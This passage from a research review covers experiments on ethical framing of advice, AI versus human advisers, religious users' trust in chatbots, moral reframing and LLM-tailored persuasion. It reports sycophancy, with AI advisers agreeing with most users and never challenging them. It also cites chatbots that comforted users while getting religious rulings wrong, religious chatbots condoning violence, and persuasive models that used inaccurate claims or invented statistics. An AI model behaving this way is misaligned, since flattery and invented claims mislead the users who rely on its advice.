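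In the die-rolling game, only the role-based message mentioned harm to other people, and this may be what persuaded participants. In the donation experiment, the role-based message used the university's nickname and invited students to imagine a friend in trouble, while the rule-based message referred to "people who are in need". Loyalty to a group and sympathy for a friend can both make people more generous even if they have no view about role ethics. Kim and colleagues point out that the benefit may depend on the recipients being fellow students. If students had to divide tickets between their own university and another, the same message might encourage favouritism.

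Better-matched messages could separate these explanations. In the die-rolling game, a rule-based adviser could say "It is wrong to take money from other workers," and a role-based adviser could say "A good worker doesn't take money from other workers." Both would mention the same harm to the same people. If the role-based message still reduced cheating more, the role would be a more plausible cause.

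The counting messages matched more closely, but this made the two traditions hard to tell apart. The rule-based message resembles a contract more than Kantian ethics. It appeals to a duty to provide good data in return for payment, which is already part of the role of a paid participant. Wen and colleagues accept that roles and norms depend on each other.

The roles were also very different from those at the centre of Confucian ethics. A son has been in that role all his life and knows what his parents expect of him, whereas a crowdworker may do a five-minute task for a stranger and never think of other crowdworkers as a community. Weak results with such roles are therefore little evidence of how people would respond to advice about what they owe their parents.

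None of these experiments compared countries, so any evidence of a link with culture comes from differences among Americans. Wen and colleagues suggest that East Asians might be more receptive to role-based advice because of their long familiarity with Confucianism, but also that Americans might find it more thought-provoking because it is unfamiliar. Resolving this would require an experiment in both East Asia and the United States.

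If the donation result holds up, it could be a reason not to adapt the framing to each country. It would mean that a message based on Confucian ethics worked better than a rule-based one on students in Virginia. If the same message also worked better in Seoul, an adviser could use it in both places.

### Trusted advice that changed nothing

The robots in these experiments delivered short scripted speeches, whereas a chatbot can answer questions and respond to what a user wants. Two recent studies compared AI and human advice in decisions about money, without varying the ethical tradition. Their results differ on which kind of advice people prefer.

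Babin and Chauhan (2026) used three economic games in *Chatbot or Humanaut*. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to share with another. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. In a stag hunt, players do best if they all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. According to a 2024 version of the paper, players preferred human advice to AI advice and were willing to pay more for it. They also cooperated and gave more after receiving human advice.

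The human and AI advice differed in content as well as source. Humans gave more specific advice and referred more to norms, while the AI guided players through the reasoning and concentrated on risk and strategy. Players given human advice may have been more generous because it talked about what people ought to do. Labelling human-written advice as AI-written, and vice versa, would show how much the source itself matters.

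*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, from November 2026, found the opposite preference and no effect on behaviour. The analysis included 572 people recruited online, some of whom served as the human advisers. The others decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant in the same way, and some received no advice.

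| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations) and its advice as much more convincing (0.91). Yet average donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The evidence that the AI's advice had no effect, compared with no advice, is weak (a Bayes factor of 2.4 in favour of no effect). The results are compatible with a reduction in donations of up to about £10, but not with an increase of much more than £1.

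Only 64% of the people who chatted with another participant believed they had talked to a human, although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. Restricting the analysis to those who believed it did not change the main results.

The highly rated AI advisers wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. They were also more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for their recommendations. This is further evidence that giving reasons can improve people's opinion of an adviser without changing how they behave.

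The AI advisers were also more agreeable than the human ones. Before the chat, participants had said how much they planned to give, and 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. None of the AI advisers openly challenged it. Most participants stayed close to their original plan, which accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations. The AI's agreeableness may explain both the high ratings and the unchanged behaviour.

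ChatGPT's advice changed more than the participants' decisions did. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it did not always suggest an amount, but when it did, the average was £36.70, within a pound of what the human advisers suggested. Neither ChatGPT nor the human advisers had instructions to encourage giving, so the experiment does not show whether a trusted AI could persuade people to give more than they had planned. To test that, researchers would have to instruct the AI to argue for a larger donation and keep to its advice when the user disagreed.

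## Religious users and advice in religious terms

Religion might seem the clearest case for adapting advice to the user. A chatbot could cite the Qur'an to a devout Muslim and leave God out when it advises an atheist. But believers do not all want the same thing from a machine, and three attitudes are easy to confuse:

- Openness to AI advice: a Catholic asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother money, and would be happy with a purely practical answer.
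- Preference for religious framing: she would rather the answer mentioned the Good Samaritan.
- Acceptance of a machine as a religious authority: she takes the chatbot's word for what her Church requires of her.

A Christian user could welcome a chatbot's advice without wanting scripture in it. Even if she welcomed scripture, she might not think that a chatbot can speak for the Church.

### How often religious people ask AI for moral advice

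*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people ask AI for moral advice more often than other people do. The researchers ran two preregistered surveys in 2025 with 695 Americans in total. Participants said how often they asked an AI chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They used the same scale for how often they prayed and attended services, and the researchers averaged these two answers into a score for religious behaviour.

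| Link with asking AI for moral advice | March 2025 (348 people) | September 2025 (347 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with how religious people called themselves | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with religious behaviour | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Increase per point of religious behaviour | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Same, adjusted for demographics and politics | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Same, adjusted only for seeking moral advice elsewhere | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.12 |

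Before any adjustment, someone who prays and attends services every day would score about two points higher on asking AI for moral advice than someone who never does either. Adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics made little difference. Adjusting for how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious, removed most of the link. Religious people seem to ask chatbots more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general.

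Religious participants also agreed more that chatbots are "trusted authorities" on moral advice. In the second survey, this link shrank by more than half after the demographic adjustments and was no longer statistically significant. Even if religious people grant chatbots more moral authority than others do, they may not grant them much. Moral authority also differs from religious authority, since a user may think that ChatGPT gives sound advice about a family quarrel without thinking that it can interpret scripture.

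Zheng and colleagues proposed several explanations for the link. Religious life may accustom people to seeking guidance from clergy, scripture and one another. It may also encourage humility or make it easier to imagine a mind without a body. A chatbot resembles a deity in some ways, since it is always available, seems to know almost everything and can be consulted in private. The researchers also thought that people who believe in objective moral truth might care less about who conveys it, but this belief did not help to explain the link. When they tested the remaining explanations together, only the habit of seeking advice and the perceived authority of chatbots still accounted for part of the link.

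Surveys like these cannot show that religion causes people to consult AI. Someone going through a divorce may both pray more and ask a chatbot more questions. The surveys also used the same response scale throughout, so a person who tends to choose high numbers will appear to pray often, consult many people and use chatbots a lot. That tendency could also explain why adjusting for other advice-seeking removed so much of the link. More than half of the participants were Christian, and each survey included only four Muslims and four Jews, so the results are weak evidence about other faiths.

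In *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, Duke University's Fuqua School of Business describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş. People who had been actively thinking about God were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations in a variety of contexts, including choosing a film. These results support a causal link from religious thoughts to greater openness to AI. But letting an AI choose a film is very different from letting it settle a moral question, and briefly thinking about God is not the same as being religious.

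Polls suggest that American Christians are both open to AI and uneasy about it. *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*, from 99.5 The Word, reports a Barna Group survey in which 48% of practising Christians said they would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, and 62% would trust its advice on achieving financial stability. In a Lifeway Research poll reported by ACTS Social, 61% of Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's effect on the faith. These findings are compatible, since a churchgoer could trust a chatbot with her own questions and still worry about its effect on her church.

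### Robots and AI programs as preachers

Believers normally reserve preaching for people with religious standing. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared machine and human preachers in three countries and three religions.

| Setting | Participants | Credibility of preacher: human / machine | Commitment after the machine's sermon |
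|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist temple, Kyoto | 398 visitors | 3.51 / 3.12 out of 5 | 68% gave money, against 80% after the human's |
| Taoist temple, Singapore | 239 visitors | Machine 1.15 points lower out of 5 | Smaller donations; fewer agreed to hand out flyers |
| Online, United States | 274 people, recruited as Christians | 7.55 / 4.40 out of 10 | 5.41 out of 10, against 6.41 for the human's |

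A temple in Kyoto has a robot called Mindar, which looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and gives a 25-minute sermon on a Buddhist scripture. Researchers paid visitors 1,000 yen (about $8) to complete a survey and let them donate any of it to the temple. Visitors who had watched Mindar were less likely to donate than those who had heard a human preacher. But visitors were not randomly assigned to a preacher, and only 39% of those who watched Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who heard the human. The two preachers also gave different sermons. The difference in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

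In Singapore, the researchers chose at random which days the temple would use a robot, and both preachers delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. This was a much better test, but recruitment lasted only two weeks, so each preacher had just a few days. The analysis also treated visitors as if the researchers had assigned each one individually, so a couple of unusual days could have affected the result more than the statistics account for.

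The American participants all read the same sermon, written by one of the researchers. Some believed a preacher had written it, and others believed an AI program had. They then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and their Christian identity. The experiment involved no money and took place before ChatGPT came out, when a sermon by an AI would have seemed stranger than it does now.

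Jackson and colleagues explain the results with a theory about costly behaviour. A priest who fasts or gives up marriage shows that he believes what he preaches, because these sacrifices would make little sense otherwise. A robot has nothing to give up, so it cannot show belief in this way. In the American experiment, the AI's lower credibility was also associated with a perception that it could not think or feel.

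The credibility scale partly builds in this conclusion, however, because one of its statements was that the preacher believes the message of the sermon. Someone who disagrees with that statement may be describing a robot accurately, and could still find the sermon wise. In Singapore, visitors also rated the temple itself as less credible when it used a robot, and this accounted for part of the drop in donations, whereas the preacher's own credibility did not. They may have objected more to the temple delegating its preaching to a machine than to hearing the *Tao Te Ching* from one.

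In these experiments, having a machine deliver the sermon lowered donations as well as ratings. In Landes's and Krügel's experiments, by contrast, people's moral judgments moved about as far whether they thought the advice came from a human or an AI. The source may matter more for religious messages, but the studies also measured different outcomes. Nobody measured whether the sermons changed listeners' moral judgments, and a visitor could accept the lesson while giving the temple less money. Listeners also hadn't asked for the sermons, which were religious in every condition. The experiments therefore don't show whether religious reasons would make a chatbot's answer more or less persuasive than secular ones.

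### What users of religious AI accept and object to

People who ask a chatbot for religious guidance often distrust the answers. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of AI-Generated Guidance*, Al-Turki, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 572 people in Saudi Arabia about using AI for religious rulings, which in Islam traditionally come from qualified scholars. About 69% had asked an AI for one at least occasionally, and 19% did so often or always, but their average trust in such rulings was 1.85 out of 5.

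Many participants complained that AI invents references, mixes the positions of different sects and cannot adapt a ruling to one person's circumstances. Some thought that it tells users what they want to hear, and some feared that it would weaken the authority of scholars. A connection to that authority would make AI more acceptable to participants, 80% of whom wanted its rulings linked to well-known sources such as the Council of Senior Scholars, a Saudi religious body.

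In the Saudi survey, participants who knew more about their religion trusted the AI less and checked its sources more often. This is compatible with the finding that religious Americans ask AI for moral advice more often, because knowledge of Islamic law differs from frequent prayer, and the Saudi survey covered rulings while the American ones covered moral advice in general. The Saudi sample may not represent the country because participants were recruited through email and social networks. The three questions about risk were all worded negatively, which could have inflated reported concern, since some people tend to agree with any survey statement.

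Only 24% of the Saudi participants said they preferred to ask an AI about things they would hesitate to ask a person. Privacy appealed more to participants in the user study behind *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one of whom expected to be more honest in her prayers with an AI that had no connection to her social circle. Others doubted that an AI could be impartial, or feared that it would distort religious texts. Even a neutral AI troubled some participants, because they saw prayer as a conversation with God that nothing should mediate. Improving the chatbot would not resolve that objection, although it applies less to someone seeking advice rather than praying.

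Users may also like answers that scholars consider wrong. In *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance* (Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), 60 Muslim Americans asked ChatGPT religious questions and rated its replies. Four experts trained in Islamic scholarship then rated the same replies and sorted the questions into three groups of about 20. The first group contained neutral requests for information, such as what to do with a gift of forbidden food. The second concerned taboo subjects such as sex. The third came from people in distress, including one who asked whether God could love someone with urinary incontinence.

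Experts' accuracy ratings fell from 92% for neutral questions to 71% for taboo ones and 53% for those from people in distress. Users' ratings went the other way and were highest for the answers to people in distress. Alam and colleagues found that warmth and reassurance could hide mistakes about Islamic law. Users and experts may have been judging different things, since a frightened person might reasonably value comfort over a complete account of the law. But if a user wants to know what her religion requires, a kind answer that is wrong does not tell her.

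According to Al-Turki and colleagues' summary, an earlier study by Alam's team found that 81% of users preferred AI-generated religious answers even though they said they trusted scholars. As with secular moral advice, people's attitudes to the source poorly predict how they respond to a particular answer.

Some of the same concerns arise with social media. *Imagining a Muslim Internet* (2026) describes a study in which Muslims in Bangladesh valued a curated "halal feed" but worried about how much of their religious life the algorithm controlled. They too wanted Islamic scholars to be involved.

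### Whether believers want religious reasons

Someone who asks whether Islam permits a particular food already wants a religious answer. Studies of such questions cannot show whether they would also want religious reasons when asking about a quarrel with a neighbour. That question doesn't call for a particular framing, so a chatbot would have to choose one.

Axios, in *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), reports research by a group of universities in which Americans expected answers to moral questions to include religion, but AI systems tended to leave it out. This is some evidence of demand for advice in religious terms, but expecting religion to appear is weaker than preferring it. A person might expect a chatbot to mention that a church offers marriage counselling without wanting to hear that divorce is a sin.

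General-purpose chatbots already change their framing when they are told a user's religion. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company for Muslims, gave the assistants situations with no specifically religious content. The general models cited the Qur'an or the recorded sayings of Muhammad in at most 4% of their first replies when they were not told the user's faith, and in 64% to 98% when they were told that the user was a practising Muslim. An assistant designed for Muslims cited scripture 97% of the time without being told the user's faith.

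The benchmark penalises assistants for pushing scripture on users who did not ask for it, and does not treat more scripture as better. A devout person may find an unrequested verse comforting, presumptuous or irrelevant. Researchers could test this by giving believers and non-believers the same verdict with either religious or secular reasons, and measuring whether their judgments changed. None of the studies above did this, so they do not show whether religious framing works better for religious users.

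### Who may speak for a religion

Religious institutions have mostly objected to machines that appear to hold authority. Zheng and colleagues cite a Vatican warning against substituting an artifact for God, and one from Pope Leo XIV about relying on AI as an oracle. They also describe an AI "priest" hosted on Catholic.com in 2024, which lost its clerical title within two days of its launch after a public backlash. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) cites Rest of World, which reported in 2023 that religious chatbots in India were speaking in the voice of God and condoning violence.

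The objection is especially detailed in Islam, where a ruling (fatwa) should come from someone qualified to give it. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) explains that a scholar's authority rests on chains of transmission, an accepted method of legal reasoning and scholarly consensus. Scholars are also answerable to their community and to God for their rulings, while responsibility for a chatbot's answer is spread among developers, institutions and those who chose its data. *When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas* (Alghifari, Artalim Zaim et al., 2026) argues that AI cannot replace a genuine mufti, a scholar who issues fatwas. Ab Razak et al. (2026) warn that automated fatwas could undermine the official muftis of each Malaysian state.

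Even a chatbot that never misquoted the Qur'an would lack the authority to issue a religious ruling. The Reverend Thomas Rich, quoted in Word In Black's *Survey One in Three Americans Trust AI as Much as a Pastor* (2026), raises a more practical concern. He says that pastors attend to a person's tone, emotion and silence as well as their words.

One reply is that a tool can help without being an authority. In the same article, the community mediator Erricka Bridgeford argues that God has long worked through human-made tools, such as medications and journaling. A rabbi interviewed for NPR's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) finds that arguing with AI over religious texts helps him understand them better, much as arguing with a human study partner might. But he says the deeper purpose of studying with a partner is to understand that person and oneself.

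Ahmad recommends that Islamic chatbots cite their sources, separate educational guidance from fatwas and show where recognised scholars disagree. The chatbots could also refer users to a human. Saudi Arabia has placed robots in the Grand Mosque complex that offer guidance in several languages and can connect pilgrims to a scholar by video call. This is close to what the Saudi survey participants asked for.

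But a disclaimer may not stop users from treating an answer as a ruling. Only about half of the Saudi participants said they often or always checked the sources an AI gave them, and the Muslim Americans gave their highest ratings to the answers in which experts found the most problems. Pointing to texts also involves interpretation, because somebody has to decide which texts are relevant. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) found that ChatGPT tended to give more permissive answers than human-issued fatwas, partly because it relied on secondary sources.

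Religious advice is harder to adapt than the other kinds because adapting it can change the advice as well as the reason for it. Telling a student not to copy an essay because God values truthfulness changes only the reason. But Sunni and Shia scholars, and the schools of law within Sunni Islam, can reach different rulings on the same question, so a chatbot that picks a school to suit the user may also change what it tells her to do. Ahmad warns that this could trap users in an echo chamber and hide legitimate disagreement. Instead of choosing a school itself, a chatbot could set out the main positions and name who holds them, or let the user say which school she follows.

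## Experiments on matching moral arguments to the listener

In many experiments on political disagreements, psychologists have argued for a single position, such as protecting the environment, in terms that suit either liberals or conservatives. They call this technique moral reframing. Because only the reason changes, these experiments are a close test of adaptive framing, although most of the arguments concern public policy rather than the listener's own choices. None of the studies of religious users gave believers and non-believers the same advice with different reasons.

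### Recasting a position in the other side's values

Moral reframing draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which originally sorted moral concerns into five groups. Psychologists call care and fairness "individualising" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In American surveys, liberals mostly endorse care and fairness, while conservatives give all five roughly equal weight.

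*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that opinion pieces and public-service announcements about the environment appealed mainly to harm and care, which matter more to liberals than to conservatives. A message that appealed to purity instead, by describing pollution as disgusting, largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

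Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, wrote an individualising and a binding argument for each of nine positions. Their individualising argument for same-sex marriage was that a ban discriminates, and their binding argument was that stable relationships make for a stable society. For universal healthcare, the individualising argument was that everyone should be able to see a doctor, and the binding argument was that universal healthcare would purify America of infectious diseases spread by the uninsured. Two arguments for the same position can therefore imply quite different things about the people they concern.

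### Replications

Later experiments have often failed to find the effect. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot study, 64% to 70% of 96 readers picked the intended value from six descriptions. But in the preregistered main experiment, with 705 US adults, none of the messages narrowed the political gap more than an ordinary environmental message.

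In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported that an appeal to patriotism and civic duty narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate this in two studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, but the gap remained in both. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, moral arguments for using AI in healthcare changed liberals' attitudes but not conservatives'.

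Results can also be mixed within one paper. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two experiments on the 2016 US presidential election and concludes overall that reframing can reduce support for a candidate. But in the second experiment, the test of whether liberals and conservatives responded differently was marginally significant for one of the three outcomes and not significant for the other two.

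The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Several early studies that found an effect compared a binding message with an individualising one, whereas Kim, Hammond and Milfont compared binding messages with one that had no particular moral frame. If conservatives dislike environmental messages about care, a message about purity will do better than one about care even if purity adds nothing. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) separates the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one. An adviser that only needs to avoid the harm of a mismatch can give everyone a reason that few people dislike.

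Two megastudies, which test many messages on one large sample, also give little support to writing separate messages for each political side. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. A message about purity raised concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 points. Republicans and Democrats mostly responded alike, differing significantly in only 12 of 90 tests. If that holds for the purity message too, campaigners could use it with everyone.

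The other megastudy, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), a message about the purity of the land led Republicans to take financial actions such as donating. But a message that collective action has worked before and feels good did so too, and it was the most consistently effective across all the outcomes.

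One of the few tests outside the United States partly replicated Feinberg and Willer's result. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 699 Turkish speakers. A message about sanctity, another name for purity, improved conservatives' attitudes to the environment, while a message about care had no significant effect on attitudes. Both messages increased donations, however, so there is less reason to prefer one if the aim is to change behaviour. The researchers suggest that the sample's collectivism may explain why the care message did not improve attitudes, but a study of one population can't test that.

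### Political labels and measured values

Most of these experiments inferred people's values from their politics. Jansson and Strimling compared this approach with measuring values directly. In 2018, they asked Americans to rate their agreement with the nine positions from −100 to 100. About a week later, participants rated the positions again after reading individualising arguments, binding arguments or none. The analysis included 375 people.

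| Average change in agreement | No argument | Individualising arguments | Binding arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

Individualising arguments, which appeal to care and fairness, persuaded both groups, while binding arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority and purity, persuaded only conservatives. Binding arguments did not persuade conservatives more than individualising ones did, so an adviser that gave everyone individualising arguments would have done at least as well as one that gave conservatives binding arguments.

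The results differed when the analysis used participants' own values, measured by a questionnaire that scored their support for each foundation from 0 to 5. Among those who read binding arguments, people with higher binding scores moved further towards the position, and people with higher individualising scores moved less. Among those who read individualising arguments, people with higher individualising scores changed more. Political ideology no longer predicted the change once the analysis included these scores.

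A rough calculation from the published models suggests that a conservative with average scores would respond about equally to binding and individualising arguments. A conservative who scored one point lower on care and fairness would move nearly 20 points further after binding arguments than after individualising ones. The averages for each political group would hide this reversal between individuals. But participants completed the questionnaire after reading the arguments, so people persuaded by an argument about fairness may then have rated fairness as more important. Average scores did not differ significantly between the experimental groups, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

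In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) matched messages about climate change to each person's most important value. Matching modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for climate policies in three experiments with 3,455 people. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion, so using it for everyone would have matched most people without asking them.

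An earlier preregistered experiment with 715 US adults, *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024), found no benefit from matching messages to people's measured values, though readers thought mismatched messages were less effective. Together with the backfire that Reinero and colleagues found, this suggests that a bad match may have a larger effect than a good one.

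### Arguments tailored by language models

Language models can easily write a different argument for every reader. To find out whether tailoring helps, researchers need to compare tailored and untailored arguments from the same model. If they compare the tailored arguments with human ones instead, they can't separate the effect of tailoring from the model's general skill.

One of the best-known positive results comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, they were 21% higher, which was not statistically significant. These figures imply that tailoring raised GPT-4's odds of persuading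 its opponent by about 50%, which on a rough calculation is only just significant.

Other experiments compared tailored and untailored messages. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages on topics including exercise, the environment and charity were more influential than non-personalised ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to harmful posts can be more persuasive when they take account of context, although a reply can suit a discussion without suiting the reader's values.

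Other studies found no clear advantage. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Hackenburg and Margetts found GPT-4's political messages persuasive, but targeted versions were not necessarily better than good generic ones. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini debated people using their demographics and personality traits. A later review lists this study among those that found no benefit from personalisation. The model did better than human arguments when it combined personal information with invented statistics, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information.

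*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes that targeted messages rarely do better than the single most persuasive message for the whole population. Beating that message is harder than beating an average generic one, but it is the relevant test for an AI adviser, which could instead look for one good framing and give it to everyone.

The largest experiments found a real but very small benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom take part in three studies, most of them discussing a political issue with a language model that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

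- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons.
- They trained models on conversations that included such information, along with demographics and political views.
- They trained a separate model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method in any study added more than one point. The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of that.

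The researchers also tested moral reframing by telling some models to connect the position to the audience's core moral values. These models did significantly worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic persuasion instruction. The facts-and-evidence instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others.

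The figure of 0.43 points probably understates the value of adapting to a person. Even a model given no information in advance could respond to what the participant wrote during the conversation, so the comparison measured only the added benefit of having information beforehand. That information also covered opinions and demographics rather than moral values. The experiments ended in May 2025, so they do not show how well current models tailor arguments.

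Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested tailored charity appeals in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. Either people or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, which were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone very different from the reader. Participants did not know about the tailoring.

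In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no significantly larger donations than generic ones. In the second, they did.

| Second experiment | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated per post (human and GPT-4.5 posts together) | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |

The increase in donations may be partly due to the human writers. The researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but recruited new writers for the second, who wrote the tailored posts for readers like themselves. Participants rated GPT-4.5's generic and tailored posts as equally persuasive, and only its mismatched posts were rated lower. However, the mismatches were extreme. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, liberal woman. A mismatch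 on only one trait would probably reduce persuasiveness less.

### Three conditions for a matching effect

Suppose a chatbot wants to persuade a man to visit his sick mother, and tells him that a good son looks after his parents. For this to work better than a general reason, three conditions must hold:

- The chatbot has identified his values correctly. He may care less about filial duty than about fairness to his sister, who has been doing all the work.
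- The argument expresses those values. "Tradition demands a visit" mentions duty but gives him little reason to go.
- He does not suspect pandering. If the chatbot began talking about dutiful sons only after he mentioned that he was Korean, he may feel that it is treating him as a stereotype.

The failures to reduce political gaps mainly cast doubt on how well the studies identified participants' values. Kim, Hammond and Milfont, and Voit and colleagues, used values that conservatives are supposed to hold instead of matching messages to each participant's own values. This could also explain the small differences between parties in the climate megastudy. A similar objection applies to the weak results for tailoring by language models, since age, gender and political views are only rough guides to what a person thinks is right. Chatbots that infer a user's outlook from language or nationality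 could make the same mistake.

Misidentifying participants' values can't easily explain the null result among the 715 Americans, because that experiment measured those values. The arguments may instead have expressed the values poorly. Kim, Hammond and Milfont's messages may have had this problem too, even though most readers could name the intended value. Readers can recognise an appeal to loyalty without being moved by it, and the researchers conclude that adding the wording of binding morals may not be enough. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that people differ in how accurately they can reframe a message, and that an online course improved their accuracy.

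The moral reframing instruction may have failed in the British experiments because the models guessed the participants' values wrongly or wrote poor moral arguments. The models may also have used moral language in place of evidence, since instructions that produced fewer factual claims generally persuaded people less.

Suspicion is a less likely explanation for these null results, since participants often had no reason to think anyone had chosen the message for them. Suspicion could matter more in everyday use, where people know what they have told a chatbot about themselves. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* describes research suggesting that reframed messages work partly because readers think the messages come from their own side. A chatbot may not get that benefit, because it has no country or parents of its own.

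Researchers testing for suspicion would have to measure it separately from persuasion. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), recent experiments varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charitable giving. This changed participants' trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Similarly, a user could follow a tailored argument despite finding it a little insincere, or ignore one they liked.

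Even when all three conditions hold, matching can add little to a general argument that already appeals to values nearly everyone shares. This would explain why arguments about care and fairness worked on both liberals and conservatives, and why GPT-4.5's generic charity posts did as well as its tailored ones. It also fits Park and colleagues' finding that matching an adviser's reasons to people's values made them hardly more likely to choose it.

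In three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans, *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* found that moral arguments against technologies such as hiring algorithms persuaded people but also made them see the issue in more moral terms. Non-moral arguments were persuasive too, but made people see the issue in less moral terms. The researchers warn that moralising an issue could make people less willing to compromise. Someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel might then feel a stronger sense of duty and have less patience with a brother who disagrees.

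### Culture and ethical tradition

None of these experiments matched arguments to a person's culture or ethical tradition, and no published experiment seems to have done so yet. The Turkish and British studies took place outside the United States, but neither compared people from different cultures. Moral foundations also differ from ethical traditions. An appeal to loyalty partly resembles role-based advice, but loyalty to a country is not a duty to a particular parent or teacher. A purity message about pollution may sound religious without mentioning God or scripture.

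*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closer, because its participants used a language model programmed to reason as either a deontologist or a utilitarian. But the researchers assigned the models at random instead of matching them to participants' outlooks. Random assignment could still reveal a matching effect if researchers recorded participants' moral leanings beforehand, then checked whether their views shifted more when the model shared those leanings. Both models would also have to recommend the same action, since participants might otherwise be responding to the recommendation rather than the reasoning.

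## How chatbots' moral advice varies by language and country

In the experiments on matched arguments, researchers chose which values each message would appeal to. A chatbot that adapted its framing to the user would have to choose the values itself, often knowing little more than the user's language and perhaps their country. Chatbots already give different moral answers in different languages, but most of this variation is not useful adaptation, because it does not bring the answers closer to the moral views of the people who speak each language.

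### The same dilemma in different languages

One dilemma in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, by Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), concerns wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when judging the story in English but sided with them when judging it in Chinese.

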